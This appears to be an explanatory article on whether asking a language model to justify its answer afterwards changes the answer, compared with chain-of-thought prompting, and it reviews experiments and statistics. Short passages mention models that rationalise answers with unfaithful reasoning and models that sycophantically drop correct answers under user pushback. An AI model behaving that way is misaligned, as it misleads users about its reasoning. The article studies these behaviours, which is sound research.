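# Asking a Model to Justify an Answer Afterwards, Compared with Chain-of-Thought Prompting: Does It Change the Answer?

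## Three ways to ask a model for an answer and its reasons

A person can ask a language model to give its reasons either before or after its answer. Reasons that come before the answer are called a chain of thought, and reasons that come after it are called a justification. The two can look almost alike on the page, but the order may affect whether asking for reasons changes the answer at all.

Suppose a user asks a model how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch, and then buys 6 more. The table gives three requests that the user could add to this question, with a plausible output for each.

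| Protocol | What the user adds to the question | Plausible output |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | State the final answer immediately. | 27 |
| Answer-then-justify | State the final answer immediately and justify your answer. | 27. The cafeteria started with 23 apples, used some for lunch and then bought more, which brings the total to 27. |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Let's think step by step. | The cafeteria starts with 23 apples and uses 20, so 3 remain. It buys 6 more, and 3 + 6 = 9. The answer is 9. |

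The wording of the top two requests comes from experiments in *Post-Reasoning* (Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2026), which compared them with each other. The wording of the bottom one comes from experiments in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022), which made it famous. The wrong answer, 27, and the right answer, 9, come from an illustration in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022). The justification in the middle row is invented. A model of late 2026 would get this sum right in every row, so the example shows only the layout.

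### How a model writes its reply

Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The prompt is all the text a model receives before it starts to write, including instructions, any examples, and the question. The model uses the prompt to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, and adds it to the end of the text. It then repeats the computation on the lengthened text until it picks a special token that marks the end. In this process, called left-to-right generation, each token depends on the tokens before it, including those the model has just written. In the bottom row of the table, the final 9 depends on the question and on "3 + 6 = 9" a few tokens earlier, while the answer in the top row depends only on the prompt.

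The sampling temperature controls how much chance affects the model's choice of each token. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same output every time. At higher temperatures it sometimes picks less probable tokens, so two runs of one prompt can end in different answers. Protocols can be compared by their flip rate, the share of questions on which two protocols give different final answers, regardless of which is right. Above temperature 0, even two runs of the same protocol will have some flip rate. Sin and colleagues ran their comparison at temperature 0, which removes most of that noise.

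Prompts may also contain worked examples. Researchers call a prompt with a few examples few-shot and one with none zero-shot. Examples strongly influence the form of the output. For most of their arithmetic tests, Wei and colleagues showed models eight questions with manually written solutions, and the models wrote out their reasoning in the same way. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) wanted answers without reasoning for part of *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, so they removed the reasoning from the examples and told the models to give only the answer.

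Most publicly used models are instruction-tuned. After training them on large amounts of text, their developers trained them further on requests and suitable replies, so that they tend to follow the instructions in a prompt. A model without that further training may respond to "State the final answer immediately" by continuing the text instead of giving an answer.

### The protocols

In direct answering, the user asks for only the answer and the model writes no reasoning before it. Asking a question without further instructions does not guarantee this. Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) point out in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* that chat models often write out the steps of a mathematics problem without being asked. This is why Sin and colleagues included the word "immediately" in their prompt.

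In answer-then-justify, the user tells the model in one message to state its answer first and then give reasons for it. Sin and colleagues added the four words "and justify your answer" and kept the rest of the prompt identical, including three worked examples. The reasons can also be numerical ratings. Huang and colleagues had ChatGPT classify a film review as positive or negative, with a confidence score, and then rate every word of the review from −1 to 1 for its importance to the verdict. Sin and colleagues note that software can stop the model as soon as the answer is complete, which saves the time and cost of generating a justification. This still counts as answer-then-justify because the request was in the prompt when the model answered.

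In chain-of-thought prompting, an instruction or a set of examples leads the model to write reasoning steps before its answer. Kojima and colleagues did this in two passes. They put "Let's think step by step" at the start of the model's answer and let it continue. Then they fed the question and the resulting text back in, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and took what came next as the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, likewise let the model reason and then asked in a further message for the single most likely answer. Both procedures query the model twice, but they are still chain-of-thought prompting because the model writes its reasoning before its answer.

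In two-message justification, the model answers directly, and only a later message asks for its reasons. According to Huang and colleagues, chat software joins the whole conversation into one text, with each message labeled by sender, and the model continues that text. The model therefore reads its own answer as part of the text when it is asked for reasons. It wrote that answer before the request was made, so the answer is the one that direct answering gives.

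Sin and colleagues put the two orders into symbols. Write $x$ for the question, $\delta$ for the instruction, $c$ for the reasons and $y$ for the answer. Answer-then-justify is

$$y \sim \text{LM}(\cdot \mid x, \delta), \qquad c \sim \text{LM}(\cdot \mid x, \delta, y)$$

and chain-of-thought prompting is

$$c \sim \text{LM}(\cdot \mid x, \delta), \qquad y \sim \text{LM}(\cdot \mid x, \delta, c)$$

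Here $\sim$ means that the model samples the item on the left from the probabilities it computes given everything to the right of the bar. Direct answering uses the same formula for $y$ as answer-then-justify, but with a different instruction in place of $\delta$.

The formulas show that a request for reasons could change an answer in two ways. Switching from direct answering to answer-then-justify changes nothing before the answer $y$ except the wording of the instruction, so any resulting change in the answer is an instruction effect. Switching from direct answering to chain-of-thought prompting also changes the wording, but it puts $c$ before the answer as well. The effect of $c$ on the answer is called the text effect. An experiment that compares only direct answering with chain-of-thought prompting measures the sum of the two effects.

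Reasoning models make the definitions harder to apply. Such a model generates hidden reasoning, often called thinking, before its visible reply, whether or not the user asked for any. According to OpenAI's guide for developers, this can take anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. The customer pays for these tokens but cannot read them. A reply of just "9" may therefore follow pages of working, in which case it is not a direct answer in the sense used here. Anthropic's documentation describes a similar arrangement for its Claude models, with a setting that turns thinking off on the models that accept it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol do not allow reasoning to be turned off, so they cannot give strictly direct answers. For their main comparison, Sin and colleagues switched hidden reasoning off in the commercial models they tested, to isolate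 the effect of the prompt.

### Rationalisation is not an order of text

Answer-then-justify is a layout in which the answer comes first and the reasons follow. Post-hoc rationalisation, though people often use the term for any justification given afterwards, means that the answer was already fixed when the model produced the reasons. This can happen whether the reasons appear before or after the answer. Lanham and colleagues note that a chain of thought comes before the answer, but "this sequential relationship does not imply a causal one". Cox and colleagues use the term pre-committed answer for one that the model has determined before its chain of thought begins.

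In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers set out to build a model that rationalises. They attached the correct answer to every training question and asked for plausible reasoning followed by that answer. The resulting text looks like an ordinary chain of thought, with the steps first and the answer at the end, even though the prompt already contained the answer.

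Reasons written below an answer are always post hoc in this sense, but they can still be true. Someone who adds 3 and 6 in their head, says "nine" and then recounts the addition has given a true post-hoc account. This kind of truth is called faithfulness, the degree to which stated reasons reflect what produced the answer. Lanham and colleagues note that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful and that reasoning that is not post hoc can be unfaithful, though it has fewer ways to be so.

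Older papers use these words differently. In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) called an explanation "reasoning" if it came before the prediction and "rationalization" if it came after. Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, also classifies systems by order, but treats whether a coherent chain of thought rationalises an answer post hoc as a separate question. The later usage is better because it lets researchers test whether an explanation that comes before the answer is a rationalisation, which the older usage ruled out by definition.

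### Where the two orders came from

Giving the answer before the reasons is the older habit. In exams, pupils mark a statement true or false and then justify the choice, and the people who built the early collections of explanations worked in much the same way.

The comparison of the two orders goes back to *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018). *e-SNLI* added explanations to an existing collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs, where the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. More than 6,000 crowd workers wrote the explanations, and each saw the correct label before writing. In one pair labeled "contradiction", an adult holds a stick in one sentence and an adult walks away empty-handed in the other. The worker explained that holding a stick means using one's hands.

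Camburu and colleagues then trained systems in both orders. These were recurrent neural networks, an earlier design than the one behind today's chatbots, and they were trained for this single task rather than prompted in the modern sense. In the version now known as predict-then-explain, a classifier chose the label, and another component took that label as its opening word and continued with an explanation. In explain-then-predict, one network wrote an explanation and a separate network chose the label from the explanation alone, without access to the sentences, which lowered accuracy by a little over two percentage points. This is stricter than chain-of-thought prompting, where the model still has the question in its context after writing its reasoning and may answer from that.

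Rajani and colleagues collected explanations for multiple-choice questions about everyday life from workers who, again, knew the right answer and had to say why it was the most appropriate. For this reason, they called it unfair to give a model such explanations at test time. They also trained a language model to write its own explanations, either before or after the prediction. For an explanation before the prediction, the input ended with the answer choices and the words "commonsense says", and for one afterwards, it ended with the chosen answer and the word "because".

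A year later, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *WT5?!*, trained a single model to answer with or without a justification. If the input began with the word "explain", the model wrote a label and then an explanation, such as "negative explanation: the acting was terrible" for a film review. Without that word, it wrote only the label. One word in the input could thus already switch the model from direct answering to answer-then-justify, although the model had to be trained to respond to it this way.

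Wei and colleagues got large general-purpose models to give their reasoning before the answer, using examples in the prompt instead of training. They preferred the term "chain of thought" to "solution" or "explanation" partly because, in earlier work, solutions and explanations typically came after the answer. They also tested a control in which the reasoning followed the answer. Kojima and colleagues then dropped the examples and showed that adding one fixed sentence to the prompt could produce step-by-step reasoning on many kinds of task. They tried it on 17 models, including instruction-tuned ones.

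Reasoning first has been the usual choice for hard problems ever since, and reasoning models do it unprompted. Sin and colleagues returned to the answer-first order in 2026 because reasoning tokens cost money and delay the answer. A request to justify the answer afterwards barely delays it, so even a small improvement from the request would be worthwhile.

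## Why a justification written later cannot alter an answer already given

If asking a model to justify its answer improves the answer, the justification itself cannot be the reason, because the model writes it after answering. The request may still make a difference, although people sometimes take this argument to prove that it doesn't.

### The argument from order

The argument starts from the way a model writes. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, express left-to-right generation as a product. For a text of $L$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_L$,

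$$p(t_1, \dots, t_L) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

The probability a language model gives each token does not depend on later tokens. Transformers, the kind of network behind most chatbots, enforce this with a restriction called causal attention, which lets the network use earlier positions in the text, but not later ones, when it computes a token.

The argument also assumes that the answer stands before the justification, that the model cannot go back and edit a token it has written, and that its weights stay the same throughout. The weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine the probabilities. As before, let $x$ be the question, $\delta$ the instruction, $c$ the reasons and $y$ the answer. Under answer-then-justify, the probability of getting a particular answer followed by a particular justification is

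$$p(y, c \mid x, \delta) = p(y \mid x, \delta)\; p(c \mid x, \delta, y)$$

To find how probable the answer is overall, add this up over every justification that could follow it. The model is certain to write one of them, if an empty one counts, so their probabilities sum to 1:

$$\sum_c p(y, c \mid x, \delta) = p(y \mid x, \delta) \sum_c p(c \mid x, \delta, y) = p(y \mid x, \delta)$$

The probability of $y$ does not depend on the justification that follows it, so software that stops the model right after $y$ gets the same $y$ as software that lets it continue. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, made this point about ChatGPT as a model judge (a model that scores other texts). They had it rate summaries and chat replies and then explain each rating. They note that if they had cut it off after the rating, the output would have looked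 just like the output of a prompt that asked only for a score.

With chain-of-thought prompting the reasons come first, and the sum works out differently:

$$p(y \mid x, \delta) = \sum_c p(c \mid x, \delta)\; p(y \mid x, \delta, c)$$

Each possible chain contributes the probability that the model writes it, multiplied by the probability that the model then answers $y$. Here the answer depends on $c$, so $c$ does not cancel. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) built a training method on this formula in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*. They mostly treat the last factor as 1 or 0, since a chain that ends with "The answer is (a)" determines the answer. In that case, all the uncertainty about the answer comes from uncertainty about which chain the model will write.

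In *The Hidden Value of Deep Technical Knowledge*, a letter to readers, the machine-learning teacher Andrew Ng compares "State the answer and then explain your reasoning" with the same request in reverse order. He advises the reverse order because a model that has to answer first will guess and then try to justify a guess that may be wrong. The fact that a later justification cannot change an earlier answer supports his point about guessing, but it doesn't prove that reasoning first gives better answers. Whether it does depends on how often the model writes a good chain of reasoning and how reliably it follows one.

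A chain of thought can also make an answer worse. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) describes a reasoning model that correctly answered 220 to a competition problem when it could use about 4,000 tokens. With 8,000 tokens, its chain began to include doubts about its count, and it changed the answer to 198.

Left-to-right generation also does not guarantee that a chain of thought influences the answer. Each token can depend on everything to its left, as Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Correlation or Causation*, but a model may ignore some of that text. They replaced GPT-4's reasoning with randomised reasoning and left the question unchanged. Accuracy on multiplication fell from 82% to 4%, but on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, it fell only from 95% to 93%, so the answers there hardly depended on the text of the chain.

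A justification written after an answer does not affect the probability that the model would give that answer, but it can still help a reader judge whether the answer is correct. If the justification contains an obvious mistake, the answer is more likely to be wrong, and the reader has reason to trust it less.

### The request still comes before the answer

In both formulas, the answer depends partly on the instruction $\delta$. Write $\delta_D$ for the instruction to answer only and $\delta_J$ for the instruction to answer and then justify. The words "and justify your answer" are already in the model's input when it answers, so $p(y \mid x, \delta_J)$ need not equal $p(y \mid x, \delta_D)$. Chiang and Lee found such a difference: ChatGPT's ratings generally agreed better with human ratings when it was asked to explain the score afterwards than when it was asked for a score only. The explanations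 cannot have caused this, and Chiang and Lee looked for the cause in the request for an explanation.

A model may well prepare for the justification while it computes the answer. The justification still cannot alter the answer, because the preparation comes from the request and the justification does not exist yet.

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) found that putting about 10,000 tokens of nonsense words before exam questions made models more likely to get some questions right and others wrong. A request for reasons might therefore change a few answers just because it adds text. To show that the content of the request also matters, an experiment has to compare it with other requests of similar length.

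If the user asks for a justification in a second message and hasn't mentioned it earlier, the request cannot affect the first answer. That answer has the same probabilities as a direct answer because the prompt is the same. If a system message announces that every answer will need a defence, the announcement is part of the prompt and may affect the answer.

The same probabilities can produce different answers, since the model may be sampling. Some noise remains even at temperature 0, and *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) traces it to the way servers group requests. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly affects the total. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the group can change that order. The probabilities for one user's prompt therefore shift slightly depending on how busy the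 server is.

Thinking Machines, an AI company, sent a model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. They were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". When the company made the calculations independent of how many requests were processed together, all 1,000 texts were the same.

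This noise matters mainly where two tokens are almost tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small model on the same texts alone and in groups of 32. The most probable token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, all among the 4.3% where the two leading candidates had the closest scores. Such near-ties are more likely to occur in a long chain than in an answer of a few tokens, and one changed token can alter everything after it. In a test on GSM8K, 53.8% of the solutions differed somewhere between the single and grouped runs.

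### Three senses of "change the answer"

Much of the confusion about justifications comes from using the phrase "change the answer" for three different events. The reasoning text can alter the first answer, the request can alter it, or the model can give a first answer and later withdraw it. The table shows which of these each protocol allows.

| Protocol | Can the request alter the first answer? | Can the reasoning text alter the first answer? | Can the model withdraw the answer later? |
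|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-then-justify | Yes | No | Yes |
| Two-message justification | No | No | Yes |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Suppose a model answers 27, gets 9 when working through the sum in its justification, and writes "Correction: 9". The correction changes neither the 27 already written nor the probability the model gave it. The 9 is a second answer, $y_2$, which the model draws from $p(y_2 \mid x, \delta, y_1, c)$. The justification of the first answer served as a chain of thought for the second.

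A model may also withdraw an answer when a user objects. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes a model that drops a correct answer because the user pushed back without offering anything new from one that corrects a wrong answer in response to relevant evidence. In both cases, the user's message and any further text from the model came after the first answer, so they could affect only the next one.

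### Accuracy and flip rate

An experiment can measure a change in answers by accuracy or by flip rate, and the two can disagree. Compare any two protocols on the same questions. Let $g$ be the share that go from wrong to right, $l$ the share that go from right to wrong, and $s$ the share that go from one wrong answer to a different wrong answer. Then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = g - l, \qquad \text{flip rate} = g + l + s$$

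In a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, switching protocols corrects 100 wrong answers, makes 100 correct answers wrong, and replaces 50 wrong answers with different wrong ones. Accuracy stays the same even though 25% of the answers change (the flip rate), so comparing accuracy alone would miss the effect of the switch.

Zhang and colleagues found that their made-up words changed accuracy on individual questions but had little effect on overall accuracy. They collected 20 answers to each question with the words and 20 without, mostly from models with reasoning turned off. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, GPT-4.1's overall accuracy differed by no more than 0.1 percentage points between the two conditions, but its chance of getting an individual question right moved by an average of 4.3 points, up on some questions and down on others. For the newer GPT-5.5, overall accuracy rose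 by 0.3 points and the average movement was 2.4 points. Some movement would appear by chance even if the words had no effect, so the researchers estimated that amount from the answers without the words and subtracted it.

A low flip rate doesn't show that a model's answers are good, though. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), a study of how the order of options affects multiple-choice answers, notes that a question never counts as a flip if the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. It also found that flips are concentrated in questions where the two leading options are close in probability. A small change in wording can change the model's answer to these questions, but usually won't when the model strongly favours one option.

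Flips can also be a sign of a wrong answer. *Order Matters in Hallucination* (2024) proposes asking each question twice, once with the answer first and once with the reasoning first, and comparing the answers. If they differ and the question has only one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. The comparison doesn't show why they differ, because the two prompts differ in wording as well as in whether the reasoning comes before the answer.

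### Splitting the gain

To separate the instruction effect from the text effect, an experimenter needs a condition between direct answering and chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model is told to reason but has to answer at once. The invented numbers below describe a single yes-or-no question asked many times at a temperature above 0.

| Condition | What stands before the answer | Probability of a right answer |
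|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | Question and instruction to answer only | 0.50 |
| Forced to answer at once | Question and instruction to reason | 0.54 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Question, instruction to reason, and reasoning | 0.78 |

The 0.78 comes from the formula for chain-of-thought prompting. Suppose the model writes a good chain with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.2. After a good chain it answers correctly with probability 0.95, and after a bad one with probability 0.10. Then

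$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.10 = 0.76 + 0.02 = 0.78$$

The instruction effect is 0.54 − 0.50 = 0.04, and the text effect is 0.78 − 0.54 = 0.24. A comparison without the middle condition would show only their sum, 0.28. The 0.04 applies only to the instruction to reason. Answer-then-justify uses a different instruction, whose effect could be larger, smaller or negative and would have to be measured separately.

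The text effect of 0.24 is an average over good and bad chains. A good chain raises the probability of a right answer from 0.54 to 0.95, and a bad chain lowers it to 0.10. The benefit would shrink if good chains became rarer, and if fewer than about 52% of chains were good, the reasoning would reduce the average probability of a right answer.

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the middle condition in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*. They interrupted reasoning models after each sentence of their reasoning, inserted the marker that ends the thinking, and added the opening words of an answer for the model to complete. They also did this before the first sentence, so that the model answered with no reasoning in an otherwise unchanged prompt. With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, this initial answer changed at some point during the reasoning in only 32% of queries, averaged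 over several kinds of task. However, a model trained to reason before answering may do unusually badly when interrupted, which would make the text effect look larger than it is.

Statisticians call this kind of split mediation analysis. It divides the total effect of a cause into a direct effect and an indirect effect, which passes through an intermediate step. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) treated the problem as the cause and the reasoning chain as the intermediate step. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) did the same for hints in the prompt that pointed to a particular answer. The direct effect was typically larger when the hint was in metadata, while the indirect effect through the reasoning was generally larger when the hint used black squares. An evaluator therefore cannot assume a fixed ratio between the two effects.

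The split can also depend on the order of the steps. In the invented example, the experimenter changed the instruction first and added the reasoning second. Suppose the experimenter had instead kept the answer-only instruction and pasted in chains written under the other instruction, and the model had then been right with probability 0.76. The text effect would have been 0.26 and the instruction effect 0.02, half its earlier size, with the total still 0.28. The split depends on the order whenever the instruction's wording affects how much the model uses the reasoning, so a report of either effect should state which comparison produced it.

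### Where the premises can fail

The order argument depends on four conditions, and each of them fails in some real systems or evaluations.

- **Nothing but the prompt comes before the answer.** Sin and colleagues checked the visible part of this: in their main tests, Sin and colleagues found the answer ahead of the justification in at least 99.6% of replies. Hidden reasoning breaks the condition even when the visible reply starts with the answer.
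- **The model writes from left to right.** Masked diffusion language models, which Yu and colleagues compared with ordinary ones, refine all positions of a text in parallel and can settle the reasoning before an answer that stands above it.
- **The weights stay fixed.** If a developer trains a model on justifications, as Sin and colleagues also did, the text of old justifications can alter the answers to new questions.
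- **The first answer counts as final.** An evaluator who accepts "Correction: 9" is scoring an answer that the model wrote after its justification.

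## What the request for a justification does to the answer

Models tend to answer slightly more accurately when they are asked to justify the answer afterwards than when they are asked for the answer alone. In the largest test so far, accuracy rose by about two percentage points on average, with almost no gain on grade-school arithmetic. The model writes the justification after the answer, so the gain must come from the request rather than the justification itself. It is less clear why the request has this effect.

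### Moving the reasoning behind the answer

In an early test from 2022, Wei and colleagues put the reasoning in their worked examples after the answers, as a control for chain-of-thought prompting. If the examples helped only by giving the model access to relevant knowledge, the reasoning should help just as much after the answer as before it. The prompt didn't ask for a justification, so the model had to pick up the new order from the examples.

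Most of the comparison used LaMDA 137B, a Google language model with 137 billion weights, but the robot-planning task used a larger model, PaLM. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Direct answering | Reasoning after the answer | Chain-of-thought prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 6.5 | 6.1 | 14.3 |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 29.5 | 30.7 | 36.7 |
| ASDiv (word problems) | 40.1 | 38.6 | 46.6 |
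| MAWPS (word problems) | 43.2 | 43.6 | 57.9 |
| Working out a date | 21.5 | 20.9 | 26.8 |
| Judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible | 59.5 | 63.0 | 85.8 |
| Planning a robot's actions | 80.8 | 83.3 | 91.7 |
| Joining the last letters of words | 5.8 | 0.0 | 77.5 |
| Tracking a coin through several flips | 49.0 | 50.2 | 99.6 |

Average accuracy over the nine tasks was 37.3% with direct answering, 37.4% with the reasoning after the answer, and 59.7% with the reasoning first. The contrast is clearest on the coin task, where guessing gets about half the questions right and LaMDA did no better than that until it wrote out the flips before answering. Wei and colleagues concluded that the reasoning does more than activate knowledge.

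The average change was almost zero, but scores on some tasks changed. Wei and colleagues repeated each test with the examples in five different random orders. On the sports task, the standard deviations were 3.0 points for direct answering and 2.0 for reasoning afterwards, so the 3.5-point gain could easily be luck. The drop on the letter task is harder to attribute to luck, because the model went from a few right answers to none under any of the five orders. Examples with reasoning at the end can therefore change a model's answers, and on the letter task they made the answers worse.

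### Adding four words to the prompt

Sin and colleagues tested for the instruction effect directly in 13 instruction-tuned models with hidden reasoning off. Ten were open models with 4 to 70 billion weights, and three were among the cheaper commercial models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini). They ran each model on nine benchmarks, using the direct prompt with and without "and justify your answer" added, which gave 117 pairs of accuracies. Accuracy was higher with the longer prompt in 99 pairs (84.62%), the same in two, and lower in 16.

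The accuracies below are averages over the 13 models. AMC and HMMT are American mathematics competitions for school pupils, GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, and BIG-Bench Hard is a mix of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Benchmark | Direct answering (%) | Gain from the request (points) | Models that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 8 | 20.4 | 4.0 | 13 of 13 |
| AMC 10 | 17.1 | 2.9 | 13 of 13 |
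| AMC 12 | 12.2 | 2.1 | 11 of 13 |
| HMMT February | 5.6 | 1.0 | 10 of 13 |
| HMMT November | 6.6 | 1.0 | 12 of 13 |
| GSM8K | 33.4 | 0.2 | 8 of 13 |
| GPQA | 40.2 | 4.3 | 11 of 13 |
| MMLU-Pro | 51.7 | 1.7 | 10 of 13 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 59.6 | 1.8 | 11 of 13 |

The mean gain over all 117 comparisons is 2.1 points and the median is 1.4. A few large gains pull the mean up. On GPQA, two Qwen3.5 models gained 15.05 and 12.81 points. Without them, the average gain on GPQA would be 2.5 points instead of 4.3.

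Sin and colleagues report an average improvement of 15.57%, which sounds much larger because it is relative to the accuracy each model had before. On the February HMMT problems, Llama-3.1 8B went from 1.44% to 2.88%, a gain of 100% in relative terms but 1.44 points in absolute terms. Those percentages would fit a set of 416 questions, with 6 solved using the short prompt and 12 using the long one. Direct answers to competition problems are mostly wrong, so a few more correct answers make a big relative difference. The gain in points is more useful for deciding whether to add the request to a prompt.

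### How far the gains can be trusted

Most of the individual gains are too small to interpret alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 35.07% to 37.31% on AMC 8. If the set has 268 questions, as the percentages suggest, that is an increase from 94 right answers to 100. Whether chance could explain the gain depends on how many answers changed in total, which Sin and colleagues do not report. If six wrong answers became right and no other answers changed, chance alone would produce a net change that large about 3% of the time. If 30 answers became right and 24 became wrong, chance alone would produce a net change of six or more about half the time.

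Sin and colleagues ran each prompt once and give no significance tests for the prompting results, though in part of their fine-tuning work they trained models three times with different random seeds. Running at temperature 0 does not remove the chance variation that comes from which questions are in the test or how the prompt is worded.

The consistency across models is better evidence. Averaged over the nine benchmarks, all 13 models gained, from 0.6 points for Gemma-3 12B to 3.8 for Llama-3.1 8B. If the extra words had no effect, the scores of 13 independent models would all change in the same direction only about once in 4,000 tries. These models are not fully independent, since they answered the same questions and several come from the same developer, but the pattern is still hard to attribute to chance. By comparison, the nonsense words that Zhang and colleagues put before exam questions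 changed the overall MMLU-Pro accuracy of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 by 0.3 points at most.

A difference between the prompts could also come from the limits on reply length. The open models could write up to 2,048 tokens in the direct condition and 4,096 when they had to justify their answer. For the commercial models, the paper's text gives a limit of 8,192 tokens for all replies, but its table of settings gives the same limits as for the open models. The limits probably had little effect, because the median answer was complete after 10.5 tokens in the direct condition and 10.9 in the other.

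A more serious problem would arise if the request for reasons led models to write some of the reasoning before the answer, because those replies would be chains of thought, and even a small share of them could raise accuracy noticeably. Sin and colleagues found that at least 99.6% of replies gave the answer before the justification and in a form the software could read. Even if every remaining reply had changed a wrong answer to a right one, accuracy would have risen by at most 0.4 points, much less than the average gain.

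However, the check covers 90 of the 117 comparisons, which matches the number for the ten open models on nine benchmarks. That leaves the commercial models unchecked, including Claude Haiku 4.5 on BIG-Bench Hard, whose 9.73-point gain is among the largest in the study. The overall result does not depend on them, because the open models alone gained 2.1 points on average. Sin and colleagues also do not separately report how often the software failed to read a direct answer. Any such failure would count as a wrong answer and make the request for a justification look better than it is.

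### Asking for something other than reasons

Asking the models to write anything at all after the answer might have improved their answers as much as asking for a justification. Sin and colleagues tested this with three of the open models, Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-3 12B and Mistral-Small 24B, keeping the questions and examples the same and changing only what the model had to write afterwards. Their comparison leaves out direct answering, so the table adds the direct-answering averages for the same three models, calculated from the main results.

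| What the model had to write after its answer | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33.71 | 41.61 | 20.77 |
| A concise summary | 32.59 | 43.54 | 20.24 |
| Its confidence, with a brief explanation | 34.53 | 44.40 | 21.05 |
| A justification | 35.88 | 45.26 | 21.76 |

Asking for a summary lowered accuracy on two benchmarks and raised it on the third, for an average change of 0.1 points. Asking for a justification raised accuracy on all three, by an average of 2.3 points. Sin and colleagues take this as evidence that the content of the request matters and that the length of the continuation does not explain the gain. The direct averages support this interpretation, since having more to write did not by itself improve accuracy across the benchmarks.

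The request for a confidence report raised accuracy by 1.3 points on average, more than half the gain from the request for a justification. The confidence request also included "a brief explanation", so it was partly a request for reasons. A request for only a percentage would have made a cleaner comparison.

The differences are also small in absolute terms. On GPQA, the gap between the confidence and justification requests is about 18 answers out of some 1,300. On MMLU-Pro, most of the gain from the justification comes from Llama-3.1 8B, which improved by 9.70 points, while Gemma-3 12B improved by 0.14 and Mistral-Small 24B by 1.10. The order of the three requests is the same on every benchmark, which is encouraging, but three models and one wording per request are limited evidence.

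### Why the results from 2022 and 2026 are compatible

Wei and colleagues found that reasoning after the answer made no difference, but Sin and colleagues found that asking for it helps. On GSM8K, the benchmark they share, accuracy barely changed in either study, moving by −0.4 points in 2022 and by an average of +0.2 points in 2026. The larger gains of 2026 came from competition mathematics and graduate science, and the 2022 test included nothing comparable.

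The 2022 experiment also had a different purpose. Wei and colleagues wanted to know whether gains of 5 to 72 points would remain if the reasoning came after the answer, and the gains clearly did not. An effect of two points could have gone unnoticed. On the sports and robot tasks, the model did 3.5 and 2.5 points better with the reasoning afterwards. These differences are about as large as the typical gain in 2026, but too small to distinguish from the variation between runs.

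The two experiments also used different models and different forms of the request. LaMDA had to infer from examples that reasons would follow, whereas the 2026 models were explicitly told and had been trained to follow instructions. This could make the newer models more responsive to the request, but nobody has tested both forms on the same model. Neither experiment suggests that asking for a justification afterwards can replace reasoning before the answer on problems that need several steps.

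### Scores from model judges

The usual test of a model judge is how well its scores match people's. Chiang and Lee had a June 2023 version of ChatGPT rate news summaries from the SummEval collection and chat replies from the Topical-Chat collection. Human raters had already scored each text for four qualities, such as coherence and fluency. Chiang and Lee sampled 20 ratings for each text and averaged them, then computed the correlation $r$ with the human scores, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 means no linear relationship.

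They tried four ways of asking. The table gives the results for summary coherence and a simple average over all eight qualities in the two collections.

| What the prompt asked for | Coherence of summaries ($r$) | Average over eight qualities ($r$) |
|---|---|---|
| The score only | 0.344 | 0.39 |
| A score, with no restriction on the form of the reply | 0.460 | 0.49 |
| The score, then an explanation | 0.557 | 0.52 |
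| An analysis, then the score | 0.635 | 0.56 |

The improvement began as soon as the prompt no longer limited the reply to a score. Chiang and Lee found that most of the unrestricted replies were still a single number, though they had first supposed that ChatGPT was explaining its scores. They concluded that what the model is allowed to write matters more than what it actually writes.

The average correlation rose by about 0.12 from "score only" to score-then-explain, but lifting the restriction accounts for 0.09 of that. Compared with the unrestricted prompt, the request for an explanation gave a higher correlation on four of the eight qualities and a lower one on the other four. Someone who compares only score-then-explain with "score only" could therefore credit the explanation with an improvement that comes mostly from dropping a harmful restriction. The unrestricted prompt also asked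 a full question and named the ends of the scale, so those changes may have contributed to the 0.09 as well.

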